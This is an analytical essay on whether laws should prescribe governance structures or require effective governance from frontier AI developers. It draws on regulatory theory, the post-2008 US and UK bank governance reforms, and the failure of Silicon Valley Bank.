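# Prescribed governance structures versus outcome-based governance requirements for AI developers

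## The two designs and how they differ

Governments have two broad ways to make a company govern its risks well. A law can prescribe a structure, naming the committees, officers or reporting lines that the company must have. Or it can impose an outcome-based governance requirement, under which the company chooses its own structure but must show that its risk governance is effective. Lawmakers now face this choice for frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

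A safe harbour falls between the two designs. The law describes one arrangement and treats any company that adopts it as compliant, but other companies can choose a different arrangement and defend it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains a safe harbour. Under any of these designs, a supervisor, which is a public authority that monitors a regulated firm over time, has to check compliance.

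### What "outcome" means

The word "outcome" causes a lot of confusion because people use it to mean at least three things. The first is less harm, such as fewer stolen models or fewer people hurt. The second is good decisions, such as holding back a model that was not ready. The third is effective governance, which means that the people responsible for a risk hear about it in time and have the power to act. An outcome-based governance requirement concerns the third and does not set a permitted level of harm.

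Outcomes are an unreliable measure of a company's governance, because a reckless company can release a dangerous model and get lucky, while a careful one can weigh the evidence properly and still be wrong. The harms that worry regulators most are also rare, so a supervisor who waited to count them would learn little, and too late. A supervisor can examine governance between accidents, but has to rely on judgement because nobody can measure it directly.

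### One duty, written three ways

One example of a governance duty is that someone independent of the product team must be able to challenge the release of a model. The product team has a launch date and usually a stake in meeting it, so its members are poor judges of their own safety tests.

Banks and their auditors usually organise this kind of challenge using the three lines model. The first line is the people who run the business and so create the risk. The second line monitors and challenges them, often under a chief risk officer, a senior executive who does not run that business. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether controls work and reports to the board rather than to management. In a model release, the product team would run the safety tests and propose a launch. The risk officer would read the results and could object. Some months later, the internal auditors would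 check whether the risk officer had seen all the results and whether any objection had ever changed anything. The auditors provide assurance, which is evidence from someone other than the responsible manager that a control works. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists a central risk function, a board-level risk committee and internal assurance among the things a regulator might require of frontier developers.

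A legislature could draft the release duty in any of the following ways. The wording is illustrative and comes from no actual statute.

| | Prescribed structure | Outcome-based requirement | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duty | The developer shall appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, has no product role, and approves or refuses each release in writing. | The developer shall ensure that someone independent of the product team can effectively challenge any release, and shall be able to show this. | The outcome-based duty, plus: a developer with a chief risk officer of the kind described counts as compliant. |
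| What the firm files | An organisation chart, the officer's job description, the signed release forms | An account of how challenge works in this firm, with records of past objections, what came of them, and audit findings | A declaration that it has adopted the described arrangement, or else the full account |
| What the supervisor inspects | Whether the post exists, who fills it, where it reports, and whether each release has a signature | A sample of past releases: who objected, what they had seen, how late they saw it, what changed | For adopters, whether the arrangement is in place; for everyone else, the sample of releases |

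Inspecting the prescribed structure might take an afternoon and requires no knowledge of AI. The outcome-based version requires much more work. The firm's filing would resemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is acceptably safe. The firm's argument, however, would be about its own decision-making. The supervisor would have to compare actual releases with the developer's safety framework, its written policy for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to train or release a model. This requires staff who can tell a serious safety test from a token one.

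The safe harbour may combine the advantages of both designs, but it could easily become a prescribed structure in practice, because a developer with a launch in six weeks will probably appoint the officer rather than justify an alternative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes food processors write their own hazard-control plans and publishes a non-binding guide to plans it would probably accept. A processor may use other controls if it can establish scientifically that they are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, warn that firms may come to treat such guides as binding and so lose the flexibility the law gives them.

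### Rules, principles and management

Coglianese and Lazer classify regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Technology-based regulation specifies equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation sets a level for the result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical. Management-based regulation applies to the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own hazards, write procedures and, usually, follow them.

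An outcome-based governance requirement is closer to management-based regulation than to performance-based regulation, because nobody measures the resulting harm. A prescribed structure is also a form of management-based regulation. Both designs regulate how a firm runs itself, but they differ in how much the law specifies. Coglianese and Lazer found that management-based rules vary widely in this respect. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required little more than a thorough evaluation of ways to use less of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents listed eight matters that operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections, and required refresher training at least every three years.

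On their account, the case for regulating management is strongest where neither performance standards nor technology standards fit well. Performance standards suit problems where government can measure the output cheaply, and technology standards suit industries where firms are alike and methods stay stable. Frontier AI seems to suit neither, because the worst outcomes are hard to observe before they happen and, although there are few firms, their methods change too quickly for a fixed technical standard. This doesn't settle how prescriptive the rules should be. Inspectors struggle to enforce vague criteria without being arbitrary, while very specific criteria prevent managers from adapting their practices to their own organisation.

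*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. In Kaplow's usage, rules get their content before people act, and standards get it afterwards, when someone judges what they did. The prescribed version of the release duty is a rule in this sense, because the developer knows in advance that it needs a chief risk officer. Much of the outcome-based version gets its meaning only when a supervisor reviews an actual release and decides whether the challenge was effective. Either version can be brief or detailed, since a rule can be as short as "two signatures on every release" and the supervisor's later decision could be extremely detailed.

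Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, compared several ways of writing one duty for stockbrokers. A "bright line" rule might require a firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. This is easy to apply but also easy to dodge, for instance by bundling small orders into large ones, and some customers would do better if the firm took longer. A principle requiring the firm to treat its customers fairly would state the real aim and be harder to dodge. Black argues that the principle's certainty depends on whether the firm and regulator share an understanding of "fairly", which the wording alone can't create. She recommends tiers, with principles on top and detailed rules beneath them in places. She also treats the safe harbour as a choice about a rule's legal status, separate from the rule's precision.

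Principles can cover conduct that no rule-maker foresaw. Black gives the example of a trading strategy at Citigroup's London office, in which five traders sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They had broken no specific rule, but the UK's Financial Services Authority fined Citigroup £4 million and took back £9.96 million of profit under two principles, one of which required the firm to organise its affairs responsibly with adequate risk management. So a supervisor can enforce an outcome-based governance duty, at least once the failure has become public and expensive. Enforcing it beforehand, when everything appears to be in order, is much harder. Black's later paper, *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010), describes how the approach rose and then fell in financial regulation around the 2008 crisis.

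### Why firms tick boxes

Box-ticking means meeting the form of a requirement without the conduct it was meant to produce. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation in 1977, arguing that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures separate from their daily work. Writing about what she called cosmetic compliance, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in 2003 that if courts and regulators go easier on firms that have compliance programmes, firms have a reason to build programmes that look good and cost little, whether or not they prevent misconduct.

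Under the prescribed version of the release duty, a developer could appoint a chief risk officer, give the officer two staff, send over the test results the night before launch, and still submit a filing in which every document is accurate.

Schuett and colleagues associate box-ticking mainly with rules, and Black thinks broad, purposive duties are hard to game. That seems right about the duties themselves, but the evidence that a firm has met them seems easier to game. A firm that must show effective challenge will produce evidence of challenge, and the supervisor will be tempted to count something, such as recorded objections. Employees can then record plenty of trivial ones. Black notes that precise targets can be gamed as easily as detailed rules, and British hospitals have gamed their targets.

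A simple model from Coglianese and Lazer helps show when a firm will make a plan but not carry it out. The firm first decides whether to pay for planning. If it does, it then learns *M*, its net payoff from carrying out the plan. If *M* is positive, the law only has to make the firm plan, because carrying out the plan is in the firm's own interest. If *M* is negative, the firm carries out the plan only when the expected penalty *P* for shelving it is larger than the loss (*P* > −*M*).

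The same analysis applies to the release duty, where setting up a challenger corresponds to planning and heeding the challenger corresponds to implementation. Heeding some objections saves the firm from an embarrassing bug, so *M* is positive and a law that merely creates the post is enough. Heeding others costs a quarter's revenue, and the firm will do so only if ignoring them costs more. A prescribed structure normally penalizes a firm for not having the post, so it should work for objections that are cheap to heed and fail for expensive ones, which are the reason for having the law. An outcome-based requirement can in principle penalize the firm for ignoring the challenger, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm which must act on its findings has a reason to hide them or to avoid finding anything. A developer's staff might stop putting objections in writing.

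Food safety provides some evidence of how flexible duties work in practice. In 2000–01 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed in depth 47 meat and poultry plants that were required to write and follow their own hazard plans. It found significant violations at 44 of them, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan and lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was adequate. The FDA visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of those visits the production line due for inspection was not running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork instead.

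Yet the food seems to have become safer. The Department of Agriculture found Salmonella 10 to 60 per cent less often than before the programme, depending on the product. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other causes could explain part of the drop, but it suggests that requirements can do some good even when much of the paperwork is bad. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think such strategies can help protect the environment, but doubt that the results are large or reliable enough for society to rely mainly on them.

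### The argument for starting with principles

The most developed argument about which way to go for frontier AI comes from Schuett and colleagues. They recommend that policymakers begin with high-level principles, for example that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level, and have regulators and independent third parties watch closely how developers comply. They suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. Governments should meanwhile build up regulatory capacity urgently, and the regime should probably become more rule-based as best practices emerge. The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

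- The risks of frontier AI change quickly, and nobody understands them well.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Frontier developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
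- Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues do not rank these assumptions, but the most important appears to be that regulators can assess developers' practices, because it separates their proposal from self-regulation. It is also in tension with the assumption that regulators know little. They answer that judging a practice is significantly easier than specifying one, and that regulators can bring in outside experts for the rest. This is plausible, but the meat inspectors were in roughly this position and could not judge the plans they were given. If regulators cannot assess practices, they cannot challenge the developer's own reading of the principle. A crude structural rule that a weak supervisor can check might then be better, at least until the supervisor has hired the right people.

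The recommendation also depends heavily on safety practices being new. Schuett and colleagues say that where good practices already exist, the main reason to hold off on rules disappears. They would consider more rules if adequate measures existed and policymakers could write them down, if others (academics, for instance) could innovate on safety about as well as developers, and if legal certainty were a key aim. They don't think those conditions hold for frontier AI overall, but they think some requirements can already be specific. One example is reporting channels for ordinary software vulnerabilities, because established bug bounty programmes offer norms to copy.

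By the same reasoning, governance might be ready for rules earlier than model testing. Companies have long used independent risk officers and internal auditors, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities are recent and keep changing. But there is little evidence yet on whether structures designed for banks would be as effective in an AI company.

The remaining assumptions matter less to the choice. Misaligned incentives weaken both designs, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, because a firm that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle will also look for loopholes in a rule. If developers coped badly with uncertainty, a safe harbour would be a fairly easy fix. Enforcement style also matters. Black expects principles to turn into detailed rules wherever a regulator punishes every misreading, because firms will demand clear boundaries.

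Regulation has not always moved in the same direction between specific rules and broad principles. US nuclear regulation began with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem overly burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, started out with more expertise than the industry.

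### Regulating the company rather than the model

A governance duty also needs a trigger, a fact that determines who must comply. Many proposals use a property of the model, typically the amount of computation used to train it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for a trigger based on the company instead, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

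Part of their case is that model thresholds go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. The part more relevant to governance is that some risks don't lie in any model. A developer might guard a dangerous algorithmic secret badly or fail to vet new staff. It might also quietly abolish an internal governance mechanism meant to prevent such failures, and a law about the properties of models would not catch that.

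If the law attaches the release duty to each "new model", for example, lawyers will argue about whether an update to an old model counts. A duty on the company can cover any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whatever the company calls it, including the decision to use a model internally.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts and regulators already have doctrines for disregarding such arrangements, and with so few frontier firms they would be easy to spot. The second, which they take more seriously, is that dangerous capabilities might spread to many smaller developers. They think regulating the largest companies would then still be necessary but might not be enough.

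None of this favours either design. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants, without endorsing any. A requirement to have a chief risk officer who reports to the board falls somewhere between the two. Writers on AI regulation often propose governance conditions as terms of a licence, but as of December 2026 no country appears to license frontier AI developers.

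### Three tests

Whether a governance law works seems to depend on how well it meets three tests, which apply equally to banks, oil platforms and AI developers.

- How does the design cope when the organisation changes? Suppose a developer merges its research and product divisions, and the chief risk officer now runs part of the combined team. A law that names the post needs an amendment or a waiver. The outcome-based duty still applies unchanged, but the supervisor must work out all over again whether the challenge is real.
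- How does the design invite box-ticking? A useful way to find out is to look for the cheapest way to comply without ever changing a release decision. Under one design that may be a risk officer with no staff, and under the other a well-written report.
- How can a supervisor verify compliance? This covers what records exist and who can see them, and also how much skill it takes to read them. A missing signature is visible to anyone. Spotting that a risk officer approved a release on the basis of the wrong tests takes someone who knows what the right tests would have been.

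## How the US and UK regulated bank governance after 2008

Banking is the obvious source of evidence on prescribed governance structures. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required its larger banks to set up risk committees and appoint chief risk officers. Because the law applied only above certain sizes, economists could later compare banks that had to comply with banks that did not. The United Kingdom let each bank decide most of its own structure but required it to assign every important responsibility to a named senior person.

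Before these reforms, ordinary company law demanded little of bank directors. *Risk Committee Regime* (2026) notes that directors at the largest US banks may have met the law's low standard for overseeing risk in the years before the crisis. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a lawsuit in which Citigroup's shareholders blamed the directors for failing to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages.

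### The American rules

Congress put the first requirement into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the crisis. Under section 165(h), the Federal Reserve had to require a risk committee at every publicly traded bank holding company (a bank's parent) with at least $10 billion in assets. The committee had to oversee risk management across the company and include at least one expert in managing risk at large, complex firms. It also had to be separate from the audit committee. *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2023) examines whether this separation affected banks' accounts.

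The Federal Reserve supplied the detail in Regulation YY. It also added a chief risk officer, a post that section 165(h) does not mention. For holding companies with $100 billion or more, the main requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) are these:

- The board must have a risk committee with a written charter and no other job. The committee reports directly to the full board.
- The committee's chair must be a director who has not worked for the company in the past three years and has no close relative who was an executive officer in that time.
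- At least one member must have experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms.
- The committee must meet at least once a quarter and keep full records, including records of its decisions about risk.
- The chief risk officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and must send the committee a report at least quarterly.
- The company must pay the chief risk officer in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of its risks.

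The Code of Federal Regulations has a similar but shorter set of rules for companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, which also requires the double reporting line. The requirement exists because a chief executive can quietly overrule a risk officer who reports to nobody else.

An examiner can check most of this list from documents, such as the charter and the minutes of the four meetings. But deciding whether a bonus scheme is consistent with objectivity requires judging how a particular person will behave, so the rule on pay is in effect a small outcome-based requirement inside a prescriptive regulation. The experience requirement is in between, because a CV shows where someone worked but not how well they did the job.

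The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks rather than their parent companies, and its Heightened Standards are far more detailed. The OCC began informally pressing large banks to meet its expectations in 2010 and turned those expectations into written guidelines in 2014 (OCC, 2025). The guidelines have legal force because the OCC can order a bank that doesn't meet them to submit a plan to fix the problem.

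Under the OCC's guidelines, a bank should have a written framework that divides risk work according to the three lines model. The guidelines also describe how each line should behave. According to the OCC's summary in the Federal Register (2025), they specify when risk managers should take a problem to the chief executive or the board, and what a business unit should do after it breaches a risk limit, including when to tell the OCC. In their reports, internal auditors should identify the root cause of any material issue. The board should have at least two independent directors, train them continually, assess its own performance every year and approve a programme for managing talent.

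One duty of bank directors closely resembles the release duty. Directors should "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" management decisions that would take the bank over the level of risk it has agreed to take. Bank supervisors call this "credible challenge", and they cannot tell from an organisation chart whether it happens.

### How the US thresholds moved

In 2018, an act of Congress raised the threshold for requiring a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion. A footnote in the Federal Register (2026) explains that the act also raised the general threshold for section 165's other standards from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply them from $100 billion. The threshold for requiring a chief risk officer stayed at $50 billion. In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 CFR Part 252* still had the same two tiers, starting at $50 billion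 and $100 billion.

In December 2025 the OCC proposed a much bigger change, which would raise the threshold for the Heightened Standards from $50 billion to $700 billion and cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. Several of those banks share a parent, so the number of banking groups covered would fall from 31 to five. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex operations, but it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. The change appears not to be final, since the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 13 November, lists no final version.

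The OCC makes the standard arguments against prescribed structure. It cites the "extreme prescriptiveness" of its own guidelines and argues that banks below the new threshold could design arrangements that suit their business, try new ways of managing risk and give directors more time for their main job. These gains are plausible, but the OCC bases them mostly on its supervisory experience and doesn't measure how much time directors spend on the guidelines or whether that time is wasted.

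The banks it releases would still have to maintain robust risk governance, so they would formally move from a prescribed structure to an outcome-based requirement. But the OCC also plans to shift its examiners' focus at these banks from internal processes to material financial risks. Schuett and colleagues recommended principles for AI developers on the condition that regulators closely monitor compliance, and the OCC's plan would reduce that kind of monitoring for banks.

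One provision in the guidelines accommodates differences between organisations fairly well. A bank may use its parent's risk framework instead of building its own if the two have substantially the same risk profile. The guidelines treat this as true whenever the bank holds at least 95 per cent of the parent's assets. That threshold is a safe harbour, so a bank below it can still send the OCC a written analysis showing that the profiles match. Without this option, a bank could have to build a separate framework because its parent bought a sizeable insurance company, even though the bank itself had not changed.

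### Banks that chose the structure

Studies of banks from before the mandate suggested that risk officers were very effective. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored roughly 70 of the largest US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk functions. The score drew on facts such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the crisis later had fewer bad loans and less tail risk (exposure to rare, very large losses). From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

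*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that US banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly not associated with better performance, and some were associated with worse.

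Neither result shows what happens when a government makes a reluctant bank adopt the same structure. Suppose ten cautious banks appoint powerful risk officers and lose 4 per cent of their assets in a crisis, while ten aggressive banks appoint none and lose 10 per cent. If the cautious banks would have lost 5 per cent without their officers, the officers account for only one percentage point of the six-point gap, and the banks' caution accounts for the other five.

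The general form of the argument is a short equation. Let *Y*₁ be a bank's loss with the structure and *Y*₀ its loss without it. Let *V* stand for banks that volunteered and *N* for banks that did not, with *E* meaning the average:

*E*[*Y*₁ | *V*] − *E*[*Y*₀ | *N*] = *E*[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | *V*] + (*E*[*Y*₀ | *V*] − *E*[*Y*₀ | *N*])

The left side is the gap a researcher can observe, −6 in the example. The first term on the right is the true effect on the volunteers (−1), and the term in brackets is the difference that would have existed anyway (−5). A legislator needs to know the effect on banks that did not want the structure, *E*[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | *N*], which is not in the equation, so even a perfect study of the volunteers would not reveal it. That effect could be close to zero, because an aggressive chief executive who has to hire a risk officer can hire a weak one.

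Ellul and Yerramilli followed banks over time, which makes it less likely that low risk came before the strong risk function. Their approach cannot rule out that a board became more cautious for some other reason, and then both promoted the risk officer and sold the riskiest assets.

Coglianese and Lazer's model suggests the same concern. Banks that appointed a risk officer voluntarily presumably expected to gain from listening to one. The mandate matters for banks that expected to lose by listening, and those banks have a reason to appoint an officer and carry on as before.

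### Banks that had no choice

Dodd-Frank required risk committees and chief risk officers only at banks above certain sizes, which allowed a better test of their effects. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, used these size thresholds and found no evidence that either the committees or the officers had a causal effect on bank risk.

They used two methods. Difference-in-differences compares the change in risk at banks that had to adopt the structure with the change at banks that did not, which cancels out anything that affected all banks equally. Regression discontinuity compares banks just above a threshold with banks just below it. A bank with $10.5 billion in assets probably resembles one with $9.5 billion in most respects. If only the larger one has to have a risk committee, a sudden drop in risk at the threshold would suggest that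 the committee caused it, but there was no such drop.

The finding is better supported for committees than for officers. Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) could not test the chief risk officer requirement in the same way because there were too few banks near $50 billion, even when they widened the range to banks with between $20 billion and $80 billion. The evidence for officers therefore comes only from difference-in-differences.

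Dodd-Frank also applied other rules at the $10 billion threshold, including annual stress tests, supervision by the new consumer protection bureau and a cap on the fees that banks could charge for debit card payments. The lack of a jump in risk at $10 billion therefore reflects the combined effect of several rules. For example, the fee cap reduced banks' revenue, which might have led some of them to take more risk and hidden a benefit from the committees, though this is speculation.

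In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, Balasubramanyan and colleagues reported strong evidence that bank risk fell after the law passed. Risk fell whether or not the mandate covered a bank, so something else must have caused the decline, perhaps stricter capital rules or the memory of 2008.

*Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a summary of the study by Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, concludes that mandating a risk committee and a risk officer does not make firms less risky. This slightly overstates the study's result, which was no evidence of an effect at banks with around $10 billion in assets. There could still be a modest effect at those banks and a larger one at banks a hundred times the size.

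Many of the biggest banks also had the required structure already, so the law changed little for them. According to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*, Fifth Third Bancorp, a Cincinnati bank with $117 billion in assets, set up a compliance committee in August 2002 and renamed it the risk and compliance committee a year later, seven years before Congress passed the law.

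René Stulz, James Tompkins, Rohan Williamson and Zhongxia Ye offer a different explanation in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021). They think a good committee need not lower risk. Banks make money by taking risks, and in their view the committee helps the board ensure that the bank takes the intended amount, which could mean taking more. The theory predicts that large, complex banks would set up committees voluntarily and that risk would not fall on average when they did. They found both, and their interviews about what the committees do partly supported the theory.

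If they are right, the null result is weaker evidence about the mandate than it first seems. A study of bank risk measures outcomes in the sense of harm, whereas a risk committee is supposed to improve governance. A fairer test would examine how often a bank exceeded its own limits, whether the directors heard about it and what they did next. Researchers can't usually see that from outside, but they could for one bank after it collapsed.

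This explanation only partly defends the mandate. Congress wrote section 165(h) after a crisis and presumably wanted fewer bank failures as well as better-informed directors. Sixteen years later, there is decent evidence that banks with strong risk functions did well in 2008, but no evidence that forcing other banks to copy them helped.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw their money all at once. It was the third-largest bank failure in US history. SVB had a California charter and the Federal Reserve as its federal supervisor (Senate Banking Committee letter, 2026), so the OCC's Heightened Standards never applied to it, although Regulation YY did.

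Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled in two years, to over $211 billion at the end of 2021. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes what went wrong. The bank's customers were concentrated in one line of business, and much of their money was above the deposit insurance limit. Managers pursued growth without adequate controls. While interest rates were low, they put a large part of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lost much of their value when rates rose in 2022.

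SVB's risk committee met more often than the legal minimum of four times a year. It met seven times in 2021 and 18 times in 2022, according to the bank's 2023 proxy statement, the document that companies send to shareholders before their annual meeting.

Silicon Valley Bank lacked a chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, during the fastest rise in interest rates for decades. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left in October, and her successor, Kim Olson, started in December, as investingLive's *SVB did not have a chief risk officer* (2023) reported from the proxy statement. Rugaber and Sweet (2023), in *Silicon Valley Bank collapsed because its managers were terrible*, put the gap at roughly a year and reported that the bank's executives had no pay incentives tied to managing risk. Regulation YY, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), requires large bank holding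 companies to have processes that integrate risk management with their pay structure.

The best argument from the SVB case for a prescribed structure is that a vacancy is easy to detect when the law requires a named post. The public learned of SVB's vacancy only in early 2023, shortly before the bank failed, but its supervisors could have noticed within weeks. Under a purely outcome-based duty, SVB could have told them that other executives were covering the work, and someone would have had to check whether that was true.

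However, SVB had bought most of the securities in 2020 and 2021, while Izurieta was still in post, so the collapse should not be blamed on the vacancy.

A bank can also satisfy a control without reducing any risk. SVB had internal limits on its exposure to interest rate changes, and it had breached them on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers changed the bank's model assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in place, which shrank the breach on paper but left the bank's actual position the same. The Federal Reserve later criticised the new assumption as poorly supported. No rule about committees would catch this. Someone would have to ask why the number had improved, which is the job of both an independent risk officer and a supervisor.

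In May 2022, examiners formally told SVB that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all ineffective. That summer they lowered its rating and began drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing the problems, but they were still drafting it when the bank failed seven months later. By then SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

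The supervisors looked past the existence of the committee and correctly decided that governance at SVB did not work, which is the kind of judgement an outcome-based requirement depends on. Supervision failed after that judgement. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that SVB's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks, and that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the weaknesses they did identify. Michael Barr, who led the review, also blamed a change in the Federal Reserve's approach to supervision, which he wrote had lowered standards and got in the way of effective supervision. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, describes this passage as the most interesting and most nebulous part of the review.

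### The dispute over what supervisors should examine

Jeremy Newell, a banking lawyer, interpreted the same events differently. He told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that bank supervision had drifted into something like management consulting. In his view, examiners spent their time on committees, policies and procedures and lost sight of the financial risks these were supposed to control. He wanted examiners to look at the balance sheet, and did not call for tougher supervision or more rules.

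The timing partly supports Newell. Examiners criticised SVB's governance in May 2022, but they did not issue a formal finding about its modelling of interest rate risk, the risk that caused its collapse, until November. But the governance findings were accurate, and they came ten months before the bank failed. If SVB had fixed its risk management that summer, it would probably have confronted the interest rate problem too. Barr and Newell disagree about what examiners should look at, but by both accounts the Federal Reserve had enough information and authority to act.

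Newell's view has since become policy. The OCC cited his testimony in its proposal on the Heightened Standards. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, limited when examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", the formal notice that tells a bank to fix something. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) requires either an actual violation of a banking law or regulation, or a practice that departs from prudent standards and has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm to the bank or the insurance fund. For anything less, an examiner may offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank does not have to show its board. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

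The agencies want examiners to put financial risks ahead of policies, process and documentation. In February, the OCC's head had already told bank chief executives that the OCC would review outstanding notices with the same focus, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

The new test could make prescribed structures easier to enforce than outcome-based requirements, even if the agency meant to move away from box-ticking. If a regulation requires a chief risk officer and the bank has none, the bank has violated the law, and an examiner can issue a notice without proving that anyone will lose money. If the bank has a chief risk officer whom everybody ignores, the examiner must show that material harm could reasonably follow. This advantage may not extend to structures prescribed in the OCC's own guidelines, because a guideline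 is not obviously a "law or regulation" under the test.

The rule does not bind the Federal Reserve, which has hired an outside firm, Starling, to lead a new review of the 2023 bank failures, including SVB's. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the aim as understanding why supervisors did not act promptly, without assigning blame. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, recalled in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026) that she had called for such a review in June 2023. According to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026), she said that a year before the collapse, supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks.

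Starling's first report contains little new evidence. It assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee had already asked the inspector general, in its July letter, whether the review was a waste of public money. Bowman nonetheless cited the review to support restructuring the Federal Reserve's supervision in testimony published on 30 November, according to *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026).

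### The UK's named managers

The British reform started from a different diagnosis. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame for the crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. On this view, a committee can be part of the problem, because no single member has to answer for what the group approves. Parliament legislated the same year, and the Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016. Two regulators run it: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England and supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates their conduct. They extended it to insurers in 2018 and to most other financial firms in 2019.

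The regulators keep a list of senior roles, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and chair of the risk committee, that nobody may take up without their approval. They also list responsibilities that each bank must assign to people in these roles, such as safeguarding the independence of the risk function and overseeing its performance. The bank largely decides who gets which responsibility. It then writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and a responsibilities map, a single document showing how responsibilities are divided across the bank and who reports to whom.

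The regime operates alongside some prescribed structure. A bank must have a chief executive, a finance chief and a chair, and separate PRA rules that began as EU law require significant banks to have a risk committee of non-executive directors. But the regime's central idea is to establish who is responsible for a task and let the bank decide how to organise the work. For the release duty from the previous section, a law of this kind would require an AI developer to name one executive responsible for effective challenge to model releases. The developer could then organise that challenge through a committee, a separate department or any other arrangement.

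Under the UK's duty of responsibility, a regulator can take action against a senior manager if it shows that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity in question, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. Parliament had first put the burden of proof on the manager, who would have had to show that they took reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement in 2016 after complaints that it was unfair.

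"Reasonable steps" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because most of what it requires is decided after something has gone wrong. The FCA's guidance narrows it somewhat. Investigators consider what the manager knew or ought to have known, whether they delegated sensibly and checked on the result, and whether they took over properly from their predecessor.

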